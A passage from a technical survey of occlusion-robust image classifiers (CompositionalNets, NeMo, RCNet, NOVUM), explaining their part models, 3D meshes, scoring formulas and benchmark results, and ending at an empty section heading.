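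Adding copy-paste and simulated weather to the training images raised average accuracy by 1.1 points. Nearly all of the gain came from occluded images, where accuracy rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. In the final phase, the winning system scored 98.0% on occluded images, 90.7% on familiar ones and only 77.5% on unfamiliar textures. The occluded images in OOD-CV-v2 contain pasted cut-outs. If the competition's did too, the training images closely resembled the test images, and the network would have been trained on that kind of occluder but would not necessarily have learned to tell which parts of an image belong to the object.

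## Recognising occluded objects by their parts

Pasting dogs and plants over the training images makes a network more accurate on occluded objects, but a pooling head still adds every cell of the feature map into the class scores. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) describe CompositionalNet, a network with an ordinary backbone and a generative model in place of the pooling head. For each class, such as bus or car, the model estimates how probable the feature map would be if the image showed that class. It treats each cell as part of either the object or something in front of it.

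### A dictionary of parts

The method starts by building a dictionary of parts without any part labels. Kortylewski and his co-authors ran VGG-16, an older convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, over the training images and scaled each feature vector to length one. They then clustered the vectors, modelling each cluster as a vMF distribution with κ fixed at 30. The mean direction μₖ of cluster k is one entry in the dictionary, which usually had 512 entries in later experiments.

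The method uses no part labels, but patches whose features lie close to the same entry tend to look alike and often show the same part of an object. In a longer version of the paper, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) found entries for the side of a school bus, the top of a bicycle wheel and the tail fin of an aeroplane.

An earlier version recorded only whether each part was present or absent in a cell. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* that it located occluders poorly unless they were plain white, partly because the yes-or-no threshold discarded information about how closely each feature matched. Switching to vMF distributions improved localisation and raised the generative model's average accuracy from 87.1% to 91.5%.

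### Several layouts for each class

The dictionary records what parts look like but not where they belong. For that, the model learns a layout: a weight αᵢₖ for every part k in every cell i, with the weights in each cell adding up to one. Under layout m of class y, the probability of the feature vector fᵢ is

P(fᵢ | y, m) = Σₖ αᵢₖ P(fᵢ | μₖ)

For a bus seen from the side, wheel parts have high weights near the bottom of the grid and close to zero near the top. Moving the wheels above the roof would make the feature map very improbable but leave a pooled average unchanged.

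Each class has four layouts, because the wheels appear in different places in the image when the bus turns. The method creates the layouts by clustering the training images of a class according to which parts appear where, without using pose labels. The arrangement of parts depends heavily on the viewing angle, so the layouts correspond roughly to viewpoints. A check against the pose labels in PASCAL3D+ showed that each layout for cars, bicycles and buses covered a fairly narrow range of horizontal angles. The layouts for aeroplanes, which also tilt and bank, were more mixed.

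### Letting an occluder model compete for each cell

The alternative to the object model is an occluder model, which uses the same dictionary but has no spatial layout because an occluder can appear anywhere. The method learns five occluder models from photographs that contain none of the target classes. Some fit plain surfaces best and others fit textured ones.

Let zᵢ be 0 if the object is visible in cell i and 1 if something hides it, and let π be the probability of occlusion, which the researchers fix in advance. The likelihood of the feature map F is then

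P(F, z | y, m) = Πᵢ [(1 − π) P(fᵢ | y, m)]^(1 − zᵢ) × [π P(fᵢ | occluder)]^zᵢ

One of the two exponents is always 0, so each cell contributes either the object term or the occluder term. Taking the larger term in every cell, and then the best layout, gives the class score:

S(y) = maxₘ Σᵢ max { log [(1 − π) P(fᵢ | y, m)], log [π P(fᵢ | occluder)] }

The model predicts the class with the highest score. The whole calculation takes one forward pass, because comparing every cell with the dictionary is a convolution.

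Suppose a 3 by 3 feature map shows a bus, and a dog covers the lower six cells. The table gives made-up base-10 log likelihoods relative to the occluder model, with π = 0.5.

| | Bus layout | Car layout | Occluder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 3 visible cells | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Each of the 6 covered cells | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total without an occluder model | −9 | −5.1 | – |
| Total with an occluder model | 3 | 0.9 | – |

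Without an occluder model, the six bad matches outweigh the three good ones, and car wins only because its layout fits the dog slightly less badly. With an occluder model, every covered cell contributes 0 to both classes, and bus wins by 2.1, meaning the features are about 125 times as probable under bus as under car. The bus score still loses the 1 that each hidden cell would have added, but it doesn't lose a further 2 because the cell fails to look like a bus. The margin would have been 6.3 with the whole bus in view, because the hidden cells would also have provided evidence.

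This behaviour depends on training as well as on the structure of the head. Besides the classification loss, training includes one term that keeps dictionary entries close to real feature vectors and another that makes the layouts fit the visible cells. The longer paper tested the effect of these terms in a CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. When cut-out objects covered 60–80% of each vehicle, accuracy was 83.3% with both terms and 58.3% with neither, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary ResNeXt. A compositional head trained only to classify therefore has little advantage under heavy occlusion.

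### Results on occluded vehicles

The CompositionalNet combines features from two layers of VGG-16. Kortylewski and colleagues tested it on images of vehicles from PASCAL3D+ with cut-outs pasted over them, and on real photographs of partly hidden vehicles from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. In the table, the first four columns of results come from models trained only on unoccluded objects.

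| Share of the object covered | VGG-16, cut-outs | CompositionalNet, cut-outs | VGG-16, real occlusion | CompositionalNet, real occlusion | VGG-16 trained on occlusion, real occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| 20–40% | 93.8% | 97.9% | 88.7% | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| 40–60% | 79.6% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| 60–80% | 62.2% | 88.4% | 63.0% | 86.3% | 80.8% |

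The two kinds of network are about equally accurate on unoccluded vehicles, so the large differences below the first row are gains in effective robustness. The task is still possible under heavy occlusion, since Kortylewski and colleagues report human accuracy of 98.3% when 60–80% of the object is covered.

For the last column, the researchers pasted objects, white boxes, noise and textured patches over VGG-16's training images. This helped a great deal, but the network was still less accurate than a CompositionalNet that had never trained on an occluded object. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test set has only 73 real photographs at the heaviest level of occlusion, where the 5.5-point gap amounts to four images. The evidence is better at 20–40% occlusion, where a 3-point gap amounts to about 23 of 768 images.

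The gap also shrinks with a better backbone. ResNeXt trained on the same pasted occlusions averaged 94.1% over the four levels, compared with 94.8% for a CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt and trained without them. Augmentation was therefore clearly worse than the CompositionalNet with VGG-16 but only slightly worse with ResNeXt, although it required a training set five times as large.

Kortylewski and colleagues also tested 100 ImageNet classes, using a ResNeXt trained with random patches blanked out as the baseline. On unoccluded objects, the CompositionalNet scored 94.2% and the baseline 97.1%. The CompositionalNet scored higher at every level of occlusion, so it keeps an advantage with more classes. At 60–80% occlusion, however, it scored 16.0% and the baseline 10.5%, which is too low for either network to be much use.

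### An independent test with a different result

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) report the most worrying comparison for CompositionalNets in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* They cropped objects of 23 classes, many of them animals, from videos with natural occlusion. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the unoccluded crops.

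| | No occlusion | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 75.1% | 59.4% |

The CompositionalNet came last of the 14 configurations tested. It was 9 points behind VGG-16 on unoccluded objects, so occlusion explains only part of its poor result. But it also lost slightly more accuracy than VGG-16 between the first column and the last, so there's no sign here that it is more robust.

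Kassaw and colleagues suggest that their scenes and classes are more complex than the vehicle images in earlier tests. A more specific explanation is that four fixed layouts of parts will fit a cat badly because, unlike a rigid bus, it can stretch, curl up or sit. The developers expected better models of articulated objects, such as animals, to help.

Misalignment may be another cause. A layout works only if the object's centre lies near the centre of the crop, and a box drawn around the visible part of an object will often be off-centre. In Kortylewski and colleagues' detection tests on real MS-COCO vehicles, a CompositionalNet scored only 60.0 with boxes from a standard proposal network, even without occlusion. Using votes from the parts to locate the object and its corners raised the score to 89.4.

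The best ordinary network in the independent test was a Swin transformer trained on blended pairs of photographs. On the subset of images that people also labelled, it came within 3 points of human accuracy at both levels of occlusion, leaving little room for improvement. It fell further behind people when artificial grids and thin lines covered the object, which leave small pieces of it visible all over the image.

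### The conflict between locating occluders and classifying objects

The values of zᵢ form a map of the hidden cells. These maps were fairly accurate, even though the network was trained with only class labels. The backbones that gave the best maps were mostly not the ones that classified best. VGG-16 features located occluders better than ResNet-50 or ResNeXt features did, and earlier layers located them better than later ones. But on real photographs with 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, a CompositionalNet built on an earlier VGG-16 layer classified 82.2% correctly, compared with 91.8% for one built on the last block of ResNeXt.

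Kortylewski and colleagues conclude that classifying an object and locating what occludes it require opposite kinds of features. Classification works better if the feature vector for a wheel stays much the same when a lamp post crosses it, but the occluder model can find the lamp post only if that vector changes. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three backbones that differ in many other ways. There is also an exception, in which the earlier VGG-16 layer did better than ResNeXt, by 88.1% to 83.3%, on images with pasted cut-outs at the heaviest level of occlusion. The researchers think that ResNeXt became tolerant of occlusion by pretraining on natural photographs, and that this tolerance carries over less well to pasted objects.

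A system can avoid some of this conflict by giving the two tasks to separate components. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) trained DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer, to distinguish 196 types of car. Pasted vegetation and rubble lowered its accuracy more than plain grey patches covering the same area, so an occluder's appearance does harm in addition to the loss of the parts it hides. Their system compares each patch of an image with patches from unobstructed cars and paints the unusual regions grey. It then estimates how much is hidden and selects a classifier trained for that degree of occlusion.

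Averaged over levels of occlusion, this method scored 18.5 points higher than a classifier trained directly on images with vegetation. It doesn't need a layout of parts, which suggests that much of the benefit can come from removing the occluder. It is worst at locating occluders when they cover most of the image. Its score for finding rubble fell from 0.94 at 20% coverage to 0.58 at 80%, where 0.5 is chance.

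### Adapting the parts to new conditions

Occlusion leaves the visible parts looking normal, but snow or an unusual paint job does not. On OOD-CV, a CompositionalNet scored only 72.0%. Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification*, reasoned that such conditions change the appearance of parts much more than their arrangement. Their method updates the dictionary with unlabelled images from the new conditions and carries over what the labelled images teach about layout:

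1. It learns a dictionary from the original training images, as before.
2. It assigns features from the new images to dictionary entries and moves each entry towards its new features. If eₖ is the average of the features assigned to part k, the updated entry is ψ eₖ + (1 − ψ) μₖ, where ψ controls how far it moves. Entries for windows, which look similar in both sets of images, hardly change.
3. It relearns the layouts from the original labelled images, using the updated dictionary.
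4. It gives the new images provisional labels and uses them to refine the layouts.

This raised accuracy on OOD-CV to 85.0%. When Kaushik and colleagues also pasted cut-outs over 60–80% of each object, accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 41.5% for the original CompositionalNet. They also measured what each stage contributed. The updated dictionary and relearned layouts raised accuracy from 69.8% to 81.6%, and the provisional labels raised it to 85.2%. The paper labels these stage-by-stage results as covering all nuisances, but they are identical to its figures for unusual shapes.

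The 85.0% is close to the 85.2% that Jesslen and colleagues report for their 3D-structured classifier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Jesslen and colleagues test their classifier without first training it on images from the new conditions, while Kaushik and colleagues' method, like the winning entry in the OOD-CV challenge, trains on such images before the test.

The adaptation images may even have been the test images. *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* confirms in its supplement that adaptation and test images were kept separate on two other benchmarks, but for OOD-CV it states only that it followed the benchmark's set-up.

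The fairest comparison is with other methods that also had access to the new images. The best of these doesn't model parts, and it scored 84.0% on OOD-CV and 47.7% under the heaviest occlusion. It started from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, while Kaushik and colleagues' method did not, so modelling parts may improve accuracy by more than the small margins between the two methods. Still, most of the improvement over an unadapted CompositionalNet could have come from access to the new images.

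### Views that have no layout

Each layout in these models is a flat record of where parts appear in the image from one range of angles, and it isn't connected to the other layouts of the same class. If all the training photographs show buses from street level, no layout will fit a bus seen from above. The classifier will then assign most of the cells to the occluder model, which is the same for every class, so little evidence for any class will remain. Adding layouts doesn't help unless the training images include the missing view.

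It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The unadapted CompositionalNet scored 76.8% on OOD-CV's unfamiliar poses, above its overall score of 72.0%, perhaps because many of those poses are close to familiar ones. Adaptation raised the score on unfamiliar poses to 89.2%, but required pictures taken from the new angles. Covering a view that appears in no image requires a model that relates the views to one another, such as a single 3D model of the bus that can be rotated to any angle.

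## Classifying an object by rendering a 3D model and comparing features

A neural mesh model replaces the unconnected layouts with a single 3D mesh for each object class, which a program can rotate to any angle. *NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) introduced these models to estimate the pose of an object whose class is given. Its method, render-and-compare, predicts the features the mesh would produce in a guessed pose, compares them with the image's features and adjusts the guess. Later systems run this method for several classes and choose the class that fits best.

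### A mesh that stores features

In computer graphics, a mesh is a surface made of small flat faces that meet at points called vertices, and each vertex usually stores a colour. In NeMo, each vertex r stores a feature vector θᵣ instead, so rendering the mesh in a pose m produces a feature map. The mesh can be crude. One version uses the same box for every object in a class, with about 1,100 vertices spread evenly over its surface.

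The backbone, a ResNet-50 with extra layers that give a finer grid, computes a second feature map F from the photograph. The cells that the rendered mesh covers form the foreground (FG), and the rest form the background (BG). The likelihood of F, for class y in pose m, is

P(F | y, m) = Π P(fᵢ | θᵣ) over FG × Π P(fᵢ | β) over BG

Here θᵣ is the feature of the vertex that lands on cell i, β is a learned background feature, and each factor is a bell curve centred on θᵣ or β. If all the curves have a width of one, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant, a sum of squared distances called the reconstruction loss:

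L(y, m) = ½ Σ ‖fᵢ − θᵣ‖² over FG + ½ Σ ‖fᵢ − β‖² over BG

A pose has a low loss when the cells under the mesh match its vertices and the other cells look like background. The second sum raises the loss of a pose that leaves half the bus uncovered, because the uncovered half is compared with background and matches it poorly.

NeMo handles occlusion much as a CompositionalNet does, by allowing the background model to explain a foreground cell in place of the object model. If both models are equally likely beforehand, the cell adds ½ min(‖fᵢ − θᵣ‖², ‖fᵢ − β‖²) to the loss. A dog in front of the bus therefore adds no more to the loss than it would beside the bus.

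Unlike a CompositionalNet, NeMo needs a pose label for every training photograph. The label gives the cell each vertex lands on, so training can move each vertex's feature towards the features at that place on many buses. Contrastive learning also trains the backbone to give different places on the object, such as the front and rear wheels, features that differ from one another and from those of the background.

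### Adjusting the pose

For a new photograph, the method works as follows:

1. The backbone computes the feature map once.
2. The program renders the mesh in 144 poses, which combine 12 horizontal angles, 4 elevations and 3 rotations within the image plane. It keeps the pose with the lowest loss.
3. The renderer is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each angle would change the loss. It moves the pose a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: m ← m − η ∂L/∂m, where η sets the size of the step.
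4. It renders the mesh again and repeats the third step until the pose settles.

Only three angles need fitting, because the experiments supply the object's centre and size.

Older render-and-compare systems rendered colours and compared pixels. If the model is a white bus and the photograph shows a red one, most of the pixels differ even in the correct pose. Gradient descent can also stop at a wrong pose. If each rendered window lines up with the neighbour of the correct window, a small turn in either direction makes the match worse. Trained features can be similar for red and white buses and still differ between the front and back of a bus. Wang and colleagues plotted the feature loss against each angle and found mostly smooth curves with one clear minimum.

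The starting pose still matters. In a version with a separate box for each subtype, such as passenger jets and fighter jets, 86.7% of the final poses were within 30° of the true pose when the search began with 144 candidate poses, 80.4% when it began with six, and 54.9% when it began with one.

### Pose estimates under occlusion and from new angles

Wang and colleagues compared NeMo with a ResNet-50 that estimates pose by classifying it into intervals of angles. The table shows the share of PASCAL3D+ images on which each method's pose error was below a given limit.

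| | Within 30°, no occlusion | Within 30°, 60–80% covered | Within 10°, no occlusion | Within 10°, 60–80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one per class | 87.6% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 9.9% |
| NeMo, detailed mesh | 84.1% | 41.3% | 60.4% | 14.5% |
| NeMo, one box per class | 86.1% | 46.8% | 61.0% | 17.1% |

NeMo is much more precise, but its advantage at the looser limit is small even under heavy occlusion. The box does slightly better than the detailed mesh. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because reducing the number of vertices in the original meshes removed important parts. Whatever the reason, the features don't need to be attached to an accurate surface, and "3D shape" in these models can mean little more than a rough position for each part.

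The occlusion model contributes less than the training. Removing it from the version with several boxes lowered accuracy within 30° from 47.1% to 44.4% under the heaviest occlusion. Replacing the trained features with those of an ImageNet network lowered accuracy to 26.9%. Wang and colleagues present the second result as the effect of contrastive learning, but the replacement network was not trained on this task, so the test probably overstates the benefit of the contrastive loss.

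Another experiment tested whether one 3D model can cover views missing from the training images. The models were trained only on front and rear views, and the test included side views. For cars, the box version of NeMo estimated the pose to within 30° on 98.0% of the familiar views and 97.8% of the unfamiliar ones, while the ResNet-50 fell from 97.2% to 52.5%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the ResNet-50 chooses among intervals of angles and had no training examples of the intervals it needed. StarMap, which locates key points on the object and works out the pose from them, is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 98.2% to 77.6%. Cars are also NeMo's best class. On ObjectNet3D, which has a wider range of objects, NeMo's accuracy within 30° ranged from 90.3% for microwaves to 3.7% for pens.

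On real photographs, the benefit depends on what makes an image unfamiliar. In Zhao and colleagues' pose tests on OOD-CV-v2, NeMo beat a ResNet-50 by 4 points on familiar images, 8 on unusual shapes and 12 on unfamiliar poses. On unfamiliar textures, contexts and weather, it led by about 1 point or less. One would expect this pattern if the mesh supplies only knowledge of geometry. Training NeMo with AugMix raised its accuracy in bad weather from 49.8% to 56.7%, so augmentation can add some of the robustness that the mesh doesn't provide.

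### From pose to class

Render-and-compare extends to classification in an obvious way. The program fits every class's mesh to the image and predicts the class and pose with the lowest loss:

(ŷ, m̂) = argmin L(y, m), over all classes y and poses m

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this with NeMo in *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare*, the first version of the paper that became *NOVUM*. NeMo did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on every test. The table also includes their own model, RCNet.

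| | No occlusion | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered | 60–80% covered | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| NeMo, extended to classes | 88.0% | 72.5% | 49.3% | 22.3% | 46.3% |
| RCNet | 99.1% | 96.1% | 86.8% | 59.1% | 86.0% |

NeMo fails here because it trains a separate backbone for each class. The car backbone learns to separate a car's headlight from its door, but nothing in its training makes it give a bus's headlight a different feature from a car's. The classes' losses also aren't on a common scale. Suppose the average squared distance per cell is usually 0.1 when the car model fits a car and 0.3 when the bus model fits a bus, because buses vary more. On a photograph of a bus, the car model might have a loss of 0.2. That is twice its usual loss but still lower than 0.3, so the program predicts a car.

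A 3D model of each class is therefore not enough for accurate classification, let alone robust classification.

### Training the meshes to differ between classes

RCNet keeps NeMo's boxes and its method of fitting poses but uses one backbone for all classes, so every mesh has to match the same feature map. It also adds a loss that separates the classes. If μ(y) is the average of all the vertex features of class y, the loss is

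L_class = −Σ ‖μ(y) − μ(y′)‖², over all pairs of different classes

Minimising this loss pushes the averages apart. The loss acts only on the averages, so a bus wheel and a car wheel can still have similar features as long as the two classes differ enough elsewhere.

These changes raised accuracy from 88.0% to 99.1% on clean images and from 46.3% to 86.0% on OOD-CV. Since RCNet introduced the shared backbone and the new loss together, the comparison with NeMo doesn't show how much each contributed.

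RCNet matches ResNet-50 on familiar images, so its higher OOD accuracy on occluded PASCAL3D+ is a gain in effective robustness. The gain is 14 points when cut-outs cover 60–80% of the object, but accuracy is still only 59.1%. One reason may be that RCNet's published loss leaves out NeMo's competition between object and background within the foreground.

RCNet's gain on OOD-CV again depends on which ResNet-50 score is used as the baseline. RCNet leads by 29 points in the first version of the paper and by 35 in a fuller version, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix. Against ResNet-50's higher score in the original OOD-CV tests, the lead would be 12 points, still larger than any gain from augmentation in the OOD-CV papers.

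The appendix also reports RCNet's results on corrupted images. RCNet was trained without augmentation and averages 90.2% accuracy, about 11 points above ResNet-50 and 3 above ViT-B/16. Its largest lead over ResNet-50 is 50 points, on the elastic transform, where it scores 96.7%. But it does slightly worse than ResNet-50 on simulated snow and zoom blur.

### When to use the slower step

Fitting every class's mesh to every image is slow, and the work grows with the number of classes. Jesslen and colleagues therefore combine RCNet with an ordinary feed-forward classifier, which predicts a class and a pose in one pass. Three rules determine how much fitting an image receives:

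1. If the feed-forward classifier gives its best class a probability above 0.95, the system accepts that class. It uses render-and-compare only to refine the pose.
2. Otherwise, it takes the three most likely classes and the three most likely poses, renders the combinations and starts fitting from those with the lowest loss.
3. If the final loss is still above 0.8, it runs the full search over all classes from many starting poses.

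(The first version of the paper gives the last threshold as both 0.9 and 0.8. The appendix uses 0.8 throughout.)

The first rule relies on softmax confidence, which is not fully reliable under distribution shift, but it did little harm in these tests. On clean and occluded PASCAL3D+ images, it admitted wrong classes only 0.2% of the time. On OOD-CV, the combined system scored 85.4%, compared with 86.0% for RCNet alone. Accuracy fell most on unfamiliar textures, from 90.3% to 88.5%.

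The second rule helps on clean images but hurts under heavy occlusion, where the feed-forward suggestions are often wrong. With only the first two rules, the share of images given both the right class and a pose within 30° of the true one rose from 85.8% to 87.6% on clean images but fell from 30.8% to 25.8% at the heaviest occlusion. Adding the third rule raised these figures to 89.7% and 32.1%, both better than RCNet alone. The rules also cut total computation by 41%.

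### Class and pose together

To grasp a bottle, a robot has to recognize it and estimate its orientation. In the next table, an image counts as correct only if the predicted class is right and the predicted pose is within 30° of the true pose.

| | No occlusion | 60–80% covered | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.8% | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| Swin-T | 83.9% | 19.5% | 24.8% |
| NeMo, extended to classes | 82.4% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
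| RCNet | 85.8% | 30.8% | 49.2% |
| RCNet with the feed-forward classifier | 89.7% | 32.1% | 49.7% |

RCNet's score on OOD-CV is about twice that of the ordinary networks. ResNet-50 predicts class and pose with separate heads, which are often right on different images. It got the class right on 57.2% of the OOD-CV images and the pose right on 51.8%. If the two were independent, it would get both right on about 30%, but it did so on 23.9%. RCNet gets the class and pose from the same fit, and both are right slightly more often than they would be if they were independent.

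With a limit of 10°, RCNet scored 24.9% on OOD-CV and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%. The paper also reports that, at this limit, ResNet-50 scored 45.6% on clean images for class and pose together but 39.0% for pose alone, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong or come from a different model.

### Fitting the shape as well

A box can't match the outline of an object, and a single shape suits some members of a class better than others. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis*, let the mesh change shape while the program fits it. Each class starts from a sphere, and a small network Ψ moves every vertex v by an amount that depends on a shape code z:

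Γ(z) = s · (v + Ψ(v, z)), for every vertex v

The factor s stretches the result in height, width and depth. Ψ learns from the 3D models in PASCAL3D+, typically 4 to 10 per class, so different values of z produce different shapes, such as different kinds of aeroplane. Each point on the surface also stores several features for different viewing directions, because a part's appearance changes with the angle. Training separates these features from individual features of other classes, whereas RCNet separates only the class averages.

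For a new image, gradient descent adjusts the pose, shape code and scale together, starting from the shape codes of the known subtypes. The predicted class is again the one with the lowest reconstruction loss. The fitted mesh also gives the object's full outline, including the part behind an occluder, although training used no labels for such outlines.

The extra flexibility of deformable meshes did not improve classification. The results for these meshes below come from the 2023 preprint of *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes*, which has its own ResNet-50 baseline.

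| Share of the object covered | ResNet-50 | Deformable meshes | RCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 94.1% | 99.1% |
| 20–40% | 91.6% | 85.0% | 96.1% |
| 40–60% | 74.1% | 67.8% | 86.8% |
| 60–80% | 42.6% | 43.2% | 59.1% |

The deformable meshes beat ResNet-50 only at the heaviest level of occlusion, and by less than a point. They also lose more accuracy than ResNet-50 at the first two levels. These classification results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method is much more robust than conventional networks. One possible explanation is that a mesh that can stretch to fit objects of its own class better can also stretch to fit objects of the wrong class. But the two mesh methods differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of flexible shape.

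### Correct classes from wrong poses

RCNet's results also suggest that classification doesn't require a close fit. On OOD-CV, it predicted the right class for 86.0% of the images, but both the right class and a pose within 30° of the true one for only 49.2%. So for about 37% of the images, it got the class right but the pose wrong by more than 30°. RCNet classified far more images correctly than ResNet-50, but its pose accuracy at the 30° limit, 51.9%, was almost the same.

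Accurate poses therefore cannot explain most of RCNet's advantage in classification. More likely, RCNet classifies better because many of the image's features match some vertex of the right class even when the mesh faces the wrong way. If so, a classifier could compare features with vertices directly, without searching for a pose. *NOVUM* does classify without rendering.

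## Neural object volumes: matching image features to a 3D arrangement of parts

NOVUM (Neural Object Volumes), which Jesslen and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024, keeps RCNet's boxes and shared backbone but classifies more simply. It compares the feature in each cell of the image directly with the features stored on the boxes, then adds up the best matches, whereas RCNet fits every class's box to the image and compares the losses.

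### Gaussians on a box

A neural object volume is a set of 3D Gaussians, soft blobs that are densest at the centre and fade with distance. Unlike a mesh, it has no faces. For each class, NOVUM spreads about 1,100 Gaussians of the same fixed width evenly over the surface of a cuboid. Each Gaussian k has a unit-length feature vector gₖ of 128 numbers. For the 12 classes of PASCAL3D+, the model stores about 13,000 of these vectors.

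The backbone is a ResNet-50 with two extra layers that produce a finer grid. It turns an image of 640 by 800 pixels into a feature map of 80 by 100 cells, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 would produce one of 20 by 25. Each cell i has a vector fᵢ, which also has 128 numbers and length one, so the dot product fᵢ·gₖ is the cosine similarity between the features of an image patch and those of a spot on the box.

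### Training with the annotated pose

The network has to learn that a certain patch of a photograph shows, say, the front left wheel of a bus. As in NeMo, the pose label supplies the pairing:

1. The backbone computes the feature map of a training photograph.
2. The program places the box for the labelled class in the annotated pose and projects the centre of every Gaussian onto the image. This gives the cell each Gaussian lands on and shows which Gaussians are on a side that faces the camera.
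3. For each visible Gaussian, a contrastive loss compares the feature in its cell with the Gaussian's own stored feature and with many wrong candidates. Gradient descent then adjusts the backbone.
4. The stored features move a little towards the new image features.

Pham, Jesslen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning*, restate the loss. For a visible Gaussian k that lands on a cell with feature f, it is

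Lₖ = −log [ exp(κ f·gₖ) / (O + w₁B + w₂C) ]

The three parts of the denominator are sums of exp(κ × similarity) over different sets of features:

- O covers gₖ and the other Gaussians of the same object, except those close to k.
- B covers a store of background features.
- C covers the Gaussians of all the other classes.

The total loss is the sum of Lₖ over the visible Gaussians. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much the background and the other classes contribute to it. Pham and colleagues list values of about 14 for κ and 0.005 for the background weight.

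Because there are so many wrong candidates, even moderate similarity to each of them can raise the loss substantially. Suppose f has a similarity of 0.9 to its own Gaussian and is compared with only 1,000 other Gaussians on the same bus. The loss is 1.46 if f has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, and 0.17 if the similarity is 0.3. A low loss therefore requires the feature of the front left wheel to be clearly different from nearly everything else on the bus. The loss leaves out close neighbours because they land on nearly the same patch, and forcing their features apart would make the backbone give different features to things that look the same.

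The sum over other classes in NOVUM's loss directly penalises similarity between the features of a bus wheel and a car wheel. Its counterpart in RCNet was less strict, because it separated only the class averages and allowed the two wheels to share a feature. Two wheels can look the same up close, so NOVUM's backbone may have to distinguish them by their surroundings, such as the height of the body above. This is possible because each feature in a deep network depends on a large area of the image. But it also means that a dog in front of the bus door could change the feature of a fully visible wheel.

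The background sum discourages shortcuts such as counting water as evidence for a boat. Cells covering the water provide background features, and the loss pushes the boat's features away from them. This doesn't remove context completely, because a hull's feature can still carry some information about the water next to it.

Gradient descent changes only the backbone. The stored features follow by a momentum update, a running average:

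gₖ ← 0.9 gₖ + 0.1 f, rescaled to length one

Each update shrinks the contribution of earlier images by a tenth, so after 22 updates less than 10% of an image's original contribution remains. The feature for a spot on the bus box therefore averages that spot over many buses of different makes and colours. Jesslen and colleagues used the same kind of update in RCNet to save computation. If no training photograph shows part of the object, perhaps the underside of the bus, the Gaussians there are never updated, so the model has their positions but no information about how that surface looks.

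For the background, which has no box or fixed set of parts, NOVUM keeps a store of features bₙ from cells outside the object in recent training images. New features regularly replace the oldest.

### Adding up the best matches

For a new photograph, NOVUM computes the feature map once and gives each class y the score

S(y) = Σᵢ max { maxₖ fᵢ·gₖ(y), maxₙ fᵢ·bₙ }

To score class y, the classifier compares each cell i of the feature map with the Gaussians of that class and with the background features, then adds up the highest similarity found for each cell. It predicts the class with the highest total. If each stored feature is the centre of a vMF distribution and all the distributions have the same κ, this total is, apart from scaling and a constant, the log likelihood of the feature map when each cell is matched to the stored feature that makes it most likely. In a check on PASCAL3D+ and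 its occluded version, estimating a separate κ for each Gaussian made almost no difference to accuracy.

In a made-up example with four locations, the first two lie on a bus and the others on the road:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match to bus | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| Best match to car | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| Best match to background | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | – |
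| Counted for bus | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Counted for car | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Bus scores higher, 3.0 to 2.4. The road adds 1.3 to both classes, so it doesn't affect the result. If a dog hides location 1, the best match there is 0.2 for both classes and 0.7 for the background. Bus still scores higher, 2.8 to 2.5. The margin is half as large because the dog hides half of the visible bus, but the dog doesn't add evidence for the wrong class.

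In that case bus would also have won without the background term, by 1.3 to 1.0. The term matters when an occluder resembles part of another class. If the dog's best match to car were 0.6 instead of 0.2, car would win by 1.4 to 1.3 without the background term. With it, both classes score 0.7 at that location, and bus again wins by 2.8 to 2.5.

Each cell contributes at least its best background match and at most 1, so a cell that matches the background at 0.7 can shift the balance between two classes by at most 0.3. An ordinary pooling head has no such limit, so a few cells with very large activations can outweigh the rest. NOVUM's protection depends on its stored background features, because an occluder unlike anything in the backgrounds of the training photographs may match them poorly, and a false match to some class could then cause a larger shift.

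Pham and colleagues, two of whom also worked on NOVUM, write the score without the background term. They also describe NOVUM's decision margin as thin. A real feature map has 8,000 cells, and if the object covers 1,000 of them, the other 7,000 add roughly the same amount to every class's score. If the cells on a bus average 0.8 for bus and 0.5 for car, and every other cell counts 0.7 for both, bus totals 5,700 and car 5,400. Bus is only about 6% ahead, even though nearly all the relevant evidence supports it.

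### Where the geometry enters

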